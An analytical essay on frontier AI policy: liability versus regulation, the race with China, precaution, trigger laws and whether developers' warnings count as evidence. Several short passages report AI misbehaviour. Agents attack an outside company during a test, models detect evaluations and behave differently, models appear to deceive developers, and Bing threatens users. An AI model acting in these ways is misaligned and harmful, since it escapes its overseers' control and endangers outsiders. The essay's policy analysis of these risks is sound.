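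Steven Shavell, an economist at Harvard Law School, explained when liability works in *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984). He compared it with safety regulation on four points.

| Point of comparison | Which system it favours | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|
| Who knows more about the risk | Liability, if the injurer knows more than the regulator | Developers know their models best, but government knows more about weapons |
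| Whether the injurer can pay for the full harm | Regulation, if it cannot | No company could pay for a global catastrophe |
| Whether the injurer may escape suit | Regulation, if it may | Investigators might never trace an engineered virus to one model |
| Cost of running the system | Usually liability, because courts act only after harm | A regulator would have only a few companies to supervise |

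A regulator that misjudges the risk will demand too much care or too little, while a company that must pay the full cost of its accidents can use everything it knows to decide how much care to take. This is the best reason to prefer liability to regulation for ordinary AI products, where the maker understands the uses and could pay for the worst accident. For frontier models, developers have a smaller advantage in knowledge over regulators. The NSA's tests are classified partly because the agency knows things about cyberattacks that developers do not, and nobody can yet calculate the chance that a model will cause a catastrophe.

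The trouble with payment is easiest to see in numbers, which here are purely illustrative. Suppose a model has a 0.1 per cent chance of causing $10 trillion in harm. The expected loss to society is $10 billion. If the developer can pay at most $1 trillion before it goes bankrupt, its own expected bill is 0.1 per cent of $1 trillion, or $1 billion. A precaution that removed the risk for $3 billion would be a bargain for society, but the company would lose money by buying it. In general, the expected bill is

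*p* × *q* × min(*H*, *W*)

where *p* is the chance of the harm, *q* the chance that a court holds the company responsible, *H* the size of the harm and *W* the company's wealth. If victims had only an even chance of winning their case, the expected bill would fall to $500 million. Even $1 trillion is generous, because the shares of a company that had just caused a disaster would collapse before anyone could sell them to pay the victims. And if the catastrophe killed nearly everyone, there would be no court.

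Gabriel Weil, an American law professor, proposed a partial remedy in 2024. Courts would award punitive damages, meaning damages beyond the victim's loss, after smaller accidents that could easily have been much worse. In the example above, the developer's expected bill is $9 billion less than the expected harm. If there were also a 10 per cent chance of a smaller accident with the same cause, punitive damages of $90 billion for that accident would make up the difference. The developer would then have good reason to buy the $3 billion precaution. However, the US Supreme Court has said that punitive damages should rarely reach ten times the compensation, so the smaller accident would have to cause about $10 billion in harm. The plan would also fail if the first serious accident were the catastrophe.

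A legislature could also help by requiring developers to buy insurance, since insurers would charge careless companies more and send their own inspectors. But insurers can go bankrupt too. The world's reinsurers, the firms that insure other insurers, had less than $1 trillion of capital between them in 2025, a tenth of the harm in the example. Some insurers are also wary of much smaller claims. Since January 2026, insurers have been able to exclude harm from generative AI by using optional clauses from Verisk, a firm that drafts standard policies.

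Nuclear power offers a precedent. Under a 1957 American law, reactor owners must buy private insurance, and after a large accident they must all contribute to a common fund. Together these provide roughly $16 billion. The law caps the owners' liability at that amount and leaves Congress to decide what to do about any further damage. Owners also need a licence to run a reactor, so insurance in that industry supplements regulation rather than replacing it.

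Shavell himself concluded that societies should often use liability and regulation together. A rule can require precautions that a company would not take voluntarily, and the threat of a lawsuit can encourage others that the regulator doesn't know about.

Some opponents of regulation also oppose strong liability. The AI LEAD Act, introduced in September 2025 by Dick Durbin, an Illinois Democrat, and Hawley, would let victims sue the developers and deployers of AI systems that harm them. Reason objects that it would impose strict liability, which requires no proof of carelessness, on the developers of "unreasonably dangerous" systems. Taylor Barkley of the Abundance Institute, a group that promotes new technology, told the magazine that such a law would have discouraged the experiments behind AlphaFold. That risk is real for a research team that cannot predict how others will use its work.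 But if neither regulators nor courts can hold a developer responsible, only its conscience and concern for its reputation restrain it.

The White House's March framework has a similar tension. The White House asked Congress to bar states from penalising developers for a third party's unlawful use of their models and, in the section on children, warned against "open-ended liability" that could lead to excessive litigation. The framework would preserve general state fraud and consumer protection laws, so many ordinary claims would survive. But it might block a claim that a developer had carelessly helped a terrorist, even though this is one of the cases where the public most needs developers to take care.

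Republicans do not all agree with the White House on this. Marsha Blackburn, a Republican senator from Tennessee, drafted a bill to carry out the president's wishes, but it would require chatbot developers to prevent reasonably foreseeable harm to users. According to Lennett (2026), in *Trump and GOP Lawmakers Push for New National AI Legislation*, it would also repeal Section 230, the law that shields online platforms from liability for what their users post. The bill includes a programme at the Department of Energy to test advanced systems for severe risks. By contrast, Cynthia Lummis, a Republican from Wyoming, proposed a bill in 2025 to protect developers from some lawsuits over professionals' use of AI if the developers published details of how their systems work.

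### The argument from competition

John McGinnis, a law professor at Northwestern University, gave an early version of the argument in *Accelerating AI* (2010). He reasoned that advanced AI would bring military power, so no major state could safely give it up without knowing that the others had done the same. No state could know this, because the research is so easy to hide. A state that held back would leave advanced AI to governments with fewer scruples. He therefore wanted the United States to fund safe research and try to develop advanced AI first.

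This reasoning is now official policy. The administration's 2025 AI Action Plan treats winning the AI race as a national security and economic imperative, according to GovCIO Media's *White House Unveils AI Action Plan to Secure Global Dominance*. Executive Order 14365, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), links American leadership in AI to "dominance across many domains". In November 2026 Scott Bessent, the treasury secretary, argued that American laboratories must keep their lead because it is the best protection against "dangerous" Chinese models being used in cyberattacks, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*.

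The strength of the argument from competition depends on how much a law would slow developers. Suppose American companies are nine months ahead. A 30-day review before each release would cut their lead in released products to eight months. The loss would not grow with each new model, because engineers can work on the next one while officials review the last. A law that slowed research by a tenth would do more damage, because the lead would shrink every year and disappear after seven and a half years. A complete pause would eliminate it in nine months. The argument is therefore strong against a unilateral pause but weak against incident reports or audits.

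Bessent's account of the race also suggests that the United States has some room to regulate. He said China was "probably many years behind" in building its own AI chips. On 16 November the Commerce Department tightened its limits on Chinese access to advanced chips, including those Chinese firms rent in overseas data centres. These controls protect the American lead whether or not Congress regulates developers at home. China also regulates its own industry. The Competitive Enterprise Institute, which worries that hasty rules could put America at a disadvantage, noted that China already had rules on personal data, disinformation and social unrest. Those rules serve the Communist Party's interests more than the world's safety, but they show that a government can compete hard and still regulate its developers.

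### What the United States and China have agreed

Supporters of regulation reply that rival states can agree on limits. Whether they will depends partly on their priorities. If each government would prefer to race ahead while the other holds back, neither can trust the other's promise without inspections. If both fear losing control of AI more than they fear coming second, each will hold back if it believes the other will too, so better communication may help considerably.

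At their Washington summit in September 2026, Trump and the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents (The Korea Times, *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel*, 2026). A new "Super Intelligence Dialogue" would meet by November, according to Berkowitz (*U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). Early that month Bessent said the two sides would use it to share testing methods and alert each other directly to serious incidents (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026).

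The dialogue has produced little so far. Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, but neither government appears to have announced a formal session by the end of the month. Bessent said afterwards that the leaders had agreed that AI "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions", according to Anews' *Trump, Xi agreed humans must stay in charge of AI military decisions* (2026). VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement from the talks contains this agreement. According to the Chinese account in Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), Xi called for the two countries to guard against AI's safety risks together and keep it under human control. China also objected to the new chip rules.

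Even an unwritten understanding goes a little further than Xi and President Joe Biden went in 2024, when they affirmed that people should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. In Shenzhen, Trump, Xi and Vladimir Putin also declared in writing that a nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought". Reagan and Gorbachev made almost the same statement in 1985, two years before they signed their missile treaty, so a declaration can at least come before a binding limit.

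Nothing the two countries have announced would slow the development of any model. An alert channel is easier to agree on than a limit on training, because each side benefits from receiving warnings and gives up little by sending them. A limit on training would require inspectors in data centres, whom the current administration is unlikely to accept. In February it told a summit in India that it rejected global governance of AI, according to the White House's *U.S. Promotes AI Adoption, Sovereignty, and Exports at India AI Impact Summit* (2026). In Shenzhen, Trump opposed "any form of globalist regulation" but also said of the technology that "we have to watch it", according to VOA.

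### Whether international law already requires regulation

Three law professors in Hong Kong, Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025), argue in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* that the precautionary principle and the right to life together require governments to regulate AI, even though nobody knows how probable a catastrophe is. The precautionary principle holds that a lack of scientific certainty is no reason to postpone protection against serious and irreversible harm. The professors argue that it has become a general principle of international law, binding on states even without a treaty on AI. Under the right to life, human rights law obliges a state to protect people from threats to their lives as well as to refrain from killing them.

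The argument is a reply to those who would wait for proof. The 1987 Montreal Protocol is a precedent for acting early. Governments agreed to cut the chemicals that damage the ozone layer, citing the need for "precautionary measures" while scientists were still establishing the cause. The protocol also restricted trade with countries that stayed out, which gave them a reason to join.

Its legal foundation is less secure. Druzin and colleagues acknowledge that lawyers still debate the exact content of the precautionary principle, and the United States has long denied that it is binding law. The country has ratified the main treaty protecting the right to life, but declared that individuals cannot rely on it directly in American courts, so a judge is unlikely to order Congress to pass an AI law. Precaution can also support the case against regulation, since those who follow McGinnis could argue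 that falling behind a hostile power is itself a serious and irreversible harm.

Even if the duty exists, it does not determine which law a legislature should pass. The Trump administration could claim to have met the duty with prosecutions, export controls and a voluntary accord. Its critics would then have to show that these measures are too weak for the danger.

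## The case for waiting for evidence, with triggers fixed in advance

Some people think nobody yet knows how dangerous frontier AI is, although supporters and opponents of new law both tend to argue as if they roughly knew. Company heads have acknowledged that a catastrophe is possible, but nobody has measured the risk or shown which rule would prevent the harm. On this view, a legislature should first gather evidence and say in advance which findings would lead to stricter law.

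Governor Newsom took part of this position when he vetoed SB 1047, writing that regulation must rest on "empirical evidence and science". The same year, Rishi Bommasani of Stanford and sixteen other researchers argued that risks should meet a high standard of evidence before governments adopt "highly committal" policies, roughly those that are hard to undo. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) quotes and criticises both statements.

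Bommasani and colleagues wanted researchers to measure marginal risk, the danger that AI adds to what older tools already make possible. If a novice can find the recipe for a poison through a search engine, a chatbot that repeats it adds little risk. They also wanted a blueprint that would match policy responses to different conditions, so that governments would know what to do as the evidence came in.

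### Collingridge's dilemma

David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, argued in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980) that a government can easily steer a new technology but cannot foresee its effects. By the time the effects are plain, people have built industries and habits around the technology, and changing it is slow and expensive. Collingridge recalled that in the early days of the motor car, a British royal commission thought dust from untarred roads was the car's most serious problem. A law based on that judgement would not have addressed crashes or exhaust fumes.

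AI law could target the wrong thing in the same way. Most frontier bills rely on a compute threshold, but the second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) found that improvements increasingly come from techniques applied after the initial training, such as letting a model compute for longer before it answers.

The dilemma is also a reason not to wait. Bengio and colleagues counted at least 700 million people using leading AI systems every week, and developers have announced hundreds of billions of dollars of investment in data centres. Each year more people would lose something if a government changed the rules. Collingridge advised preferring decisions that are easy to correct. That favours a modest law that Congress can easily amend over both a permanent ban and doing nothing until the industry is too large to change.

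### AI as normal technology

Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, and Sayash Kapoor, a doctoral candidate there, made the best-known argument for patience in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They use "normal" to mean comparable to electricity or the internet, which changed a great deal, but over decades. Electric power brought little measurable gain in productivity for nearly 40 years after Edison opened his first generating station, because factory owners first had to redesign their buildings and their workers' jobs. If AI spreads at a similar speed, legislators will have time to notice problems and correct them.

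*AI Is Not Normal Technology*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, argues that AI's effects may well arrive gradually at first, but that it does not follow that AI resembles earlier technologies. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves accept that slow adoption offers little protection against misuse. In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (Knight First Amendment Institute, May 2026), they note that an attacker can do harm without waiting for any organisation to adopt AI.

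Narayanan and Kapoor's answer to catastrophic misuse is resilience, a society's ability to withstand and recover from harm. When computer worms began to spread across the internet, software companies paid people to report faults, tested their programs automatically and repaired them faster. Governments did not restrict access to computers. Laboratories that make DNA to order can likewise screen orders for dangerous sequences, which would hinder a bioterrorist whether or not AI had helped. They think restricting models would help less, because published models are only months behind the best closed ones. A restriction would therefore delay misuse by a few months, and a leak or a cheaper training method could end that delay early.

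Narayanan and Kapoor call a government intervention "extraordinary" to the extent that it does three things:

- restricts an activity because of harm that people expect but have not yet seen
- burdens companies that are not directly responsible for the harm
- bypasses the normal process of making law

The more of these apply, the stronger the justification must be. The test is a good argument against a decree that bans a chatbot because a criminal might misuse it, but a much weaker one against rules on how developers contain their own models. The attack on Hugging Face has already happened, and the agents belonged to the company that a containment rule would bind. Such a rule would also hardly be extraordinary if Congress passed it in the ordinary way.

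Narayanan and Kapoor also want legislators to act. They support reporting of harmful events, transparency requirements, protection for whistleblowers and legal protection for outside researchers, because these help whether or not AI turns out to be a normal technology. A review in Jotwell, a journal about legal scholarship, adds that their argument does not extend to laws on present harms such as deepfakes. Narayanan and Kapoor disagree with supporters of the FRONTIER Act mainly about restricting models and much less about finding out what they do.

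### Whether waiting produces evidence

A legislature that waits for evidence needs somebody to produce it. Casper and colleagues argue that demanding a lot of evidence before regulating can delay the rules that would produce it. Without such rules, developers can withhold the evidence. In 2023, for example, Microsoft's Bing chatbot threatened some of its users. The company fixed the problem but never published a report on the technical and managerial choices behind it, so other researchers could not learn from the failure.

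The available evidence is lopsided. Researchers can more easily measure whether a model makes an openly offensive remark than whether it changes how people think over several years. They also have more to say about failures that have happened before. The space shuttle *Challenger* broke apart in 1986 after nine successful missions, which had encouraged engineers to neglect warnings. Companies also employ or fund many of the scientists who study AI.

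Industries have used calls for more research to delay regulation. In 1965 a cancer doctor told Congress to take no action on tobacco without "reasonably positive evidence". Tobacco and fossil fuel companies later exploited the remaining uncertainty. This history is a reason to ask what people who call for more evidence are doing to obtain it, though it does not show that every such call is dishonest.

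Casper and colleagues distinguish substantive regulation, which limits what developers may do with their systems, from process regulation, which governs how they go about it. In food regulation, a ban on an ingredient is substantive and a nutrition label is a process rule. The distinction settles part of the dispute. Ignorance can be a legitimate reason to postpone substantive rules, but it is a reason to adopt process rules at once, because they reduce that ignorance. The paper lists 15 process measures, including registration of models, outside risk assessments, records of computing power and reports of incidents. As of February 2025, the European Union had fully adopted nine of these measures. The United States had fully adopted one, a government institute to study AI, and state laws passed since then have added several.

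Casper and colleagues probably underrate the burden of a registration rule when they call its downside "practically negligible". Safety staff have to spend time on reports, which are worthwhile only if officials read them. But even on a generous estimate, that burden is small compared with the burden of delaying or forbidding a product.

### What a year's wait costs

The expected cost of putting off a rule for a year is

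*p* × *h* × *s* × *L*

where *p* is the chance that the risk is real, *h* the chance of the harm in that year if it is, *s* the share of the harm that the rule would prevent, and *L* the loss. Suppose, purely for illustration, that the risk has a one-in-ten chance of being real, that the yearly chance of harm would then be 2 per cent, that the rule would prevent 30 per cent of it, and that the loss would be $5 trillion:

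0.1 × 0.02 × 0.3 × $5 trillion = $3 billion

If the rule would cost less than $3 billion a year, waiting is the more expensive choice on these figures.

A pandemic could plausibly cause a loss in the trillions, since estimates of the damage from COVID-19 exceed $5 trillion. Other harms would be far smaller. *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI* (Karnofsky, 2024) cites an estimate of $10 billion for NotPetya, a cyberattack that spread around the world in 2017. The other inputs are at least as uncertain, and people with different positions on AI law dispute different ones.

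| Input | Value above | The dispute | Cost of a year's wait if only this input changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance the risk is real | 0.1 | Some opponents of new law think it tiny; supporters of a ban think it close to 1 | $30 million at 0.001; $27 billion at 0.9 |
| Chance of harm that year | 0.02 | Amodei's warning about the next six to twelve months suggests a higher figure | $30 billion at 0.2 |
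| Share the rule would prevent | 0.3 | Supporters of approval expect more from a power to refuse release; Narayanan and Kapoor think restrictions could make matters worse | $6 billion at 0.6; a saving of $1 billion at −0.1 |
| Loss | $5 trillion | A pandemic and a cyberattack differ enormously | $6 million at $10 billion |

Narayanan and Kapoor would object to estimating the risk at all. An insurer can estimate the chance of a car accident from past accidents, and a poker player can calculate the odds from the rules of the game. AI catastrophe has no past cases and no precise model, so forecasters rely on personal judgement, and their answers often differ by orders of magnitude. This is a good objection to anyone who presents $3 billion as a finding. But a legislature that declines to estimate the risk still has to decide whether to act, and its decision will imply some view of the odds.

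The calculation is more useful for finding how likely the risk must be to justify a given law. With the other inputs as above, the cost of waiting is $30 billion multiplied by the chance that the risk is real. A reporting law that cost $100 million a year would be worth having if that chance were above one in 300. A licensing law that cost $10 billion a year and prevented the same share of harm would be worth having only if the chance were above one in three. People who disagree widely about the risk can therefore agree on the reporting law.

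The case for waiting is stronger if a mistaken law would be hard to repeal. Suppose that a rule costs $1 billion a year, that a year of research would settle whether the risk is real, and that Congress would leave the rule in place for ten years even if the research showed it to be useless. Acting now costs $1 billion in the first year, plus a nine-in-ten chance that the rule proves useless and wastes another $9 billion. The expected total is $9.1 billion, about three times the $3 billion cost of waiting. If Congress would repeal a useless rule promptly, acting now costs only the first $1 billion. An expiry date in the statute would have much the same effect as prompt repeal.

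However, the argument depends on a year's wait settling the question. If it does not, Congress will face the same choice next year, and the cumulative chance of harm will grow with each further delay. If the risk is real and the chance of catastrophe is 2 per cent a year, the chance within ten years is 18 per cent, and higher if AI systems become more dangerous in that time.

The sum also treats every loss as one that money can compensate. Waiting is valuable because it preserves the chance to decide later with better information, and an irreversible disaster destroys that chance. It makes sense to spend more than the expected dollar loss to avoid such a disaster, though the formula does not show how much more.

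### Writing the trigger first

Under a trigger law, Congress would pass the statute now, but the heavier duties would begin only when a stated event or measurement occurred. The Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024), also by Karnofsky, describes the same structure for companies and regulators. If a model has a certain dangerous capability, the developer must delay it until certain protections are in place. People who expect the capability soon can vote for such a law because they expect it to bring strict protections soon, and people who think the capability will never arrive can vote for it because they expect to pay for little more than some tests.

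Karnofsky's main example of a trigger is a model that could advise a malicious person on making a chemical, biological or nuclear weapon. The person might have a college education, $50,000 and six months, but no relevant expertise. The trigger would be met if the model gave that person a substantial chance of success, perhaps more than 10 per cent. The developer could then release the model only if determined users reliably failed to get such help from it, and would have to store the weights where terrorists were very unlikely to obtain them.

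Nobody can directly test whether a model helps people make a biological weapon, because the test would produce one. Evaluators could instead ask volunteers to do equally difficult laboratory work with a harmless organism, and compare those who had the model's help with those who did not. Karnofsky calls the hardest practical version of this test a "limit eval". If a model shows the capability on it, no further experiment can offer much reassurance, and the developer should assume that the danger is real. Karnofsky also sketched six capabilities that might serve as triggers.

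| Capability | What might show it |
|---|---|
| Guiding a novice to a basic chemical or biological weapon | Novices with the model complete a safe task of similar difficulty |
| Raising a modest state weapons programme to the level of the best experts | Moderately skilled scientists complete safe tasks that normally need top experts |
| Raising a modest state hacking programme to the level of the best intelligence services | Typical state-level hackers break into the systems of organisations that have agreed to the test |
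| Finding serious software flaws dramatically faster | Security researchers with the model find far more of them |
| Making professional persuasion dramatically cheaper | Trials compare the cost per changed vote with that of ordinary campaigning |
| Automating AI research, or dramatically speeding it up | AI does the work of a leading research team at a similar cost, or progress far outpaces that of 2022–2024 |

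Whether a trigger law survives in court can depend on who takes the measurement. In 1985 Congress passed a statute that would cut federal spending automatically whenever the deficit exceeded a yearly target, and it gave the decisive calculation to the Comptroller General. The Supreme Court struck down that part in 1986 because Congress could remove him from office, so he could not carry out a law. An AI trigger would be safer if an executive agency such as CAISI took the measurement, using tests that it ran or checked itself. If developers alone took it, each would decide when its own burdens began.

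The consequence also has to be automatic. Mehta observes that people can discover a risk without acting on it, and wants working groups that have agreed, before anything goes wrong, how to isolate a network or withdraw access. By contrast, the FRONTIER Act would let the commerce secretary decide whether to issue an order, even after a finding of imminent danger. An automatic duty also achieves little without people who can enforce it, so the essay *Radical Optionality* argues for building government expertise while the need for it is still uncertain.

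### How a trigger fails

A trigger can fire too late if it relies on measurements of the past. Since 1991 American regulators have had to restrict a bank as its capital falls past set levels, yet Silicon Valley Bank was still in the highest capital category in its last reports before it collapsed in March 2023. AI tests can also miss a danger when a model detects that it is being tested, which Bengio and colleagues say has become more common.

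One remedy is to set the trigger early, so that the duties begin when a model comes close to the capability. Another is to combine two kinds of measurement, because a single threshold gives a company reason to stay just below it. Mehta would tie safeguards to a running average of recent progress, updated every few weeks or months, and tighten them immediately if a test showed a sudden jump.

Politicians can also weaken or replace a trigger they set earlier. Congress relaxed the deficit law's targets when it repaired the law in 1987, and replaced them in 1990 to avoid very deep cuts. Vague wording makes triggers easier to evade. An early OpenAI policy referred to "meaningfully improved assistance" with a weapon, and lawyers could dispute for months what counts as meaningful. The Carnegie Endowment paper itself suggests that voluntary commitments include an escape clause releasing a company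 if a less careful rival is close to overtaking it, which almost every company in a race could claim.

Supporters of a ban think the whole approach is reckless. *There Is a Solution to AI's Existential Risk Problem*, another LessWrong text, discusses a treaty based on if-then commitments and includes the objection that this means racing to the brink and hoping to be able to stop. The objection is strongest against a trigger that measures loss of control itself, because by then nobody may be able to enforce the law. It is weaker against a trigger that measures an earlier step, such as giving novices help with weapons, when people can still withdraw the model.

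### Whether events have already met the triggers

*Retroactive If-Then Commitments*, a LessWrong essay, suggests that people in 2020 might have promised to pause if an AI system appeared to deceive its developers or pretended to share their aims. It argues that companies should pause now because models have done such things, or nearly done them. But anyone who sets a condition afterwards can choose one that has already been met. People in 2020 might also have assumed that only a very powerful system would behave this way, and weaker ones turned out to do it too. That may be a good reason to discount the behaviour, or it may be an excuse for ignoring a trigger that has been met.

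Karnofsky's list gives a fairer test because he published it in December 2024. Bengio and colleagues report that in 2025 several companies added safeguards to new models because their tests could not rule out that the models might give novices meaningful help with biological weapons. Those results would have set off a trigger with a safety margin, but not one that required proof of the capability.

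The trigger for AI research is harder to judge. Amodei's September essay claimed that recursive self-improvement, the process Karnofsky had in mind, had already begun. Whether the acceleration is "dramatic" depends on a numerical threshold, which a legislature would have to set before companies had a reason to dispute it.

The attack on Hugging Face in July fits none of the six descriptions well. Karnofsky's two cyber triggers concern help to state hackers and the faster discovery of flaws, but in this case a company's own agents attacked an outsider during a test. He had warned that the most important risks might not be the ones receiving attention. A trigger law should therefore name events as well as capabilities. One such event could be an unauthorised attack by a developer's own system, a condition the July attack would have met on its first day. The company would then have to stop similar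 tests until outside experts had approved its containment.

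## Whether a developer's warning is evidence of danger

A trigger law would let legislators rely only on measurements and ignore what company heads say. Few such measurements exist yet, and much of the case for regulation therefore depends on statements by the people who build the systems.

American courts normally exclude second-hand statements, but they make an exception when an absent witness said something so damaging to their own interests that a reasonable person would have said it only if they believed it. Company heads' warnings seem to fit this exception, because they invite regulation and may frighten investors. Shares slipped on the first trading day after Amodei's September essay, according to ABC News' *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax,' says there is a 'SICK conspiracy'* (2026). Altman had written that weekend that pacing would be "well worth this cost".

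Sceptics reply that the warnings help the companies. Some call them advertising, because saying that a product is dangerous enough to need special laws implies that it is very capable. *Reproducibility is not construct validity* (2026), a paper on how organisations communicate about AI, cites Anthropic as a company that stresses catastrophic risk while presenting its own safety frameworks as a model for others. A company that seems careless about risk may also lose consumers' trust and face questions from investors.

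Gavin Baker, a technology investor, made nearly the opposite complaint in August 2026, blaming Amodei for adding to the public's dislike of AI, which has contributed to opposition to data centres (Kahn, 2026, *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a 'DMV for AI'*). If Baker is right, the warnings are bad advertising for the industry. They could still help Anthropic if worried customers moved to the company they thought most careful.

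### The charge of regulatory capture

The more serious accusation is regulatory capture, in which an industry shapes its own regulation to its advantage. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) names three conditions that make capture more likely: rapid innovation, an industry that knows more than its regulators, and resources concentrated in a few firms. AI meets all three. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) points out that capture can happen without corruption. Officials who know they lack expertise ask the people who have it, many of whom work for the companies.

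On 14 October 2025, David Sacks, then the White House AI adviser, replied to a post by Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic. He accused the company of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" and held it mainly responsible for a "state regulatory frenzy" that he said was damaging start-ups, according to Pietsch's *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering* (2025). His reasoning was that compliance has a fixed cost, which a large company can bear more easily than a start-up.

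Amodei answered a week later in *A statement from Dario Amodei on Anthropic's commitment to American AI leadership* (2025). He wrote that California's SB 53 exempts companies with less than $500 million in annual revenue, and that Anthropic had proposed an early version of that exemption. Anthropic's revenue was then running at $7 billion a year. He slightly overstated the exemption, because smaller frontier developers must still report on their models and on serious incidents. When Sacks repeated the charge in August 2026, Amodei replied that Anthropic tries to propose rules that slow the frontier companies and favour smaller competitors.

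The exemption is good evidence against the simplest form of the charge, that Anthropic wants to burden start-ups with paperwork, but it doesn't rule out subtler forms. Anthropic already published a safety framework, so a law requiring one cost it less than it would cost a large rival that had none. Amodei also wants rules that address the risks of published weights, which would mainly affect developers whose business differs from his. However, KQED reported that he had "mixed feelings" about SB 1047, California's stricter bill, because he thought its tests were too rigid. His reservations suggest that Anthropic did not simply want the highest possible barrier.

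President Trump argued differently on 14 September 2026, asking when the leaders of any industry had ever called for regulation that, if strongly implemented, would drive them into "oblivion and bankruptcy". He was mocking their business sense, but his question undercuts Sacks's argument, because companies that ask for rules that would ruin them are speaking against their own interest, and rules that protected them from competition would not bankrupt them. The Independent News' *Trump dismisses AI safety concerns as 'hoax'* reports that Sacks questioned that weekend whether the motive for slowing down was "purely altruistic", and told the companies to pace themselves without the government. Amodei's answer, in effect, is that a company that slows down alone falls behind those that do not.

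Big companies have asked for regulation before. Philip Morris, the largest American cigarette maker, supported the 2009 law that gave the FDA power over tobacco. Critics nicknamed it the Marlboro Monopoly Act, because limits on advertising would help the best-known brand keep its customers. They may have been right about the motive, but cigarettes were still deadly. A company's motive is a reason to trust its word less, but it doesn't affect facts that other people can check. Legislators can also read a bill to see whom it burdens.

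### What companies asked for and what they lobbied for

A company that believes its own warnings should support rules that would reduce the danger, including some that cost it money. AI developers have a mixed record of doing so.

In May 2023 Altman told senators that government intervention would be "critical" and proposed a licensing agency, according to O'Brien's *Sam Altman pleads with Congress to regulate 'increasingly powerful' A.I. systems* (2023). When he returned to the Senate in May 2025, Ted Cruz asked how harmful a "heavy-handed prior approval" process would be, and Altman said "disastrous". Lima-Strong's *Transcript* (2025) also records that he wanted "sensible" regulation that "does not slow us down", and that he agreed with Amy Klobuchar that a risk-based approach made sense. He was the only one of the four witnesses who did not think NIST needed to set standards, though he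 said they could be helpful.

Cruz's wording invited that answer, since hardly anyone defends heavy-handed rules. But a licence is a form of prior approval, and Altman did not defend the one he had proposed. OpenAI's models had become more capable since his proposal, which by his own earlier reasoning should have strengthened the case for licensing. The politics had also changed, with a new president and a new Senate majority that opposed regulation. By 2026 OpenAI was asking for a federal disclosure law and reportedly favoured giving the White House power to block unsafe models. Altman's requests seem to have followed changes in the politics at least as closely as changes in the danger.

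*Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models* (2023) reports that Google, Microsoft and others pressed the European Union to regulate businesses that build products on general-purpose models rather than the models' developers. In Washington, OpenAI and other companies publicly welcome oversight but have at times privately warned against measures they find too burdensome, according to Hindustan Times.

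A company can want regulation and still think a particular bill is bad, so these objections do not prove that its warnings are insincere. They do show that a company gives up very little by welcoming regulation in general. A request for a specific duty that would bind the company itself, such as Amodei's request for evaluators inside his own company's offices, is better evidence of sincerity.

### How far a warning should move a doubter

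Suppose a doubter puts the chance that frontier AI is seriously dangerous at 10 per cent. Suppose also that companies would issue warnings 80 per cent of the time if the danger were serious, and 40 per cent of the time if it were not, because warnings can be useful to them anyway. In 1,000 such situations, the danger would be serious in 100, and companies would warn in 80 of those. It would not be serious in the other 900, and companies would warn in 360 of those. The danger would therefore be serious in 80 of the 440 situations where companies warned, or about 18 per cent.

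The same calculation is shorter in odds:

odds after the warning = odds before × (chance of a warning if the danger is serious ÷ chance of a warning if it is not)

The doubter's odds start at 1 to 9. The ratio, which matters more than how alarming the warning sounds, is 80 ÷ 40 = 2. This raises the odds to 2 to 9, which is again 18 per cent.

| Chance of a warning if danger is serious | Chance of a warning if it is not | Ratio | 10 per cent becomes |
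|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 80% | 1 | 10% |
| 80% | 40% | 2 | 18% |
| 80% | 10% | 8 | 47% |
| 30% | 40% | 0.75 | 8% |

The first row represents the view that the warnings are pure marketing. The third row describes companies that would almost never warn without cause. In the last row, companies facing a serious danger tend to hide it, as tobacco companies did for decades, so a warning is slightly reassuring.

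Silence from the companies would also have been evidence, in that case against danger. With the figures of 80 and 40 per cent, a doubter who put the probability of danger at 10 per cent should have lowered it to about 4 per cent if no warning had come. Anyone who holds that the warnings are not evidence must also hold that silence would have been no reason to lower that probability.

The dispute over sincerity matters less for some laws than for others. In the earlier illustration of the cost of waiting, the break-even chance was one in 300 for a reporting law and one in three for a licensing law. This doubter would therefore support the reporting law and reject the licensing law both before and after hearing the warning.

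### Cost, resignations and agreement among rivals

A warning is stronger evidence of danger when the speaker gives up something for it that a person who did not believe it would probably not give up. Jacob Coxon gave up his job at Anthropic, and WLRN quotes him as saying that AI could "kill us all in a decade". Sacks and Cruz shared posts asking whether he had coordinated with non-profits that warn about AI and donate to liberal causes. Taylor Budowich, who runs a group that supports Trump's AI agenda, called the demands for regulation "naked political activism". Coxon said the decision to leave was his own.

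Help with publicity would not show that Coxon was insincere, since a sincere person would also want people to listen. A promise of another job would matter more, because Coxon would then have had less to lose by resigning. In any case, a resignation can show only that someone believes a claim, not that the claim is true.

The public also hears about the people who leave and seldom about those who stay. Suppose that a company has 2,000 employees, and that in any year each has a 0.1 per cent chance of resigning with a public warning if the danger is not serious and a 0.3 per cent chance if it is. At least one such resignation is then 86 per cent likely without serious danger and almost certain with it. Because the second probability is only about 1.15 times the first, news of a resignation raises the doubter's estimate of the chance of serious danger only from 10 to 11 per cent. Six resignations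 in a year would be much stronger evidence than one. The July letter, signed by more than 1,200 laboratory staff, should likewise count for more than any single departure, although signing was a much smaller sacrifice than resigning.

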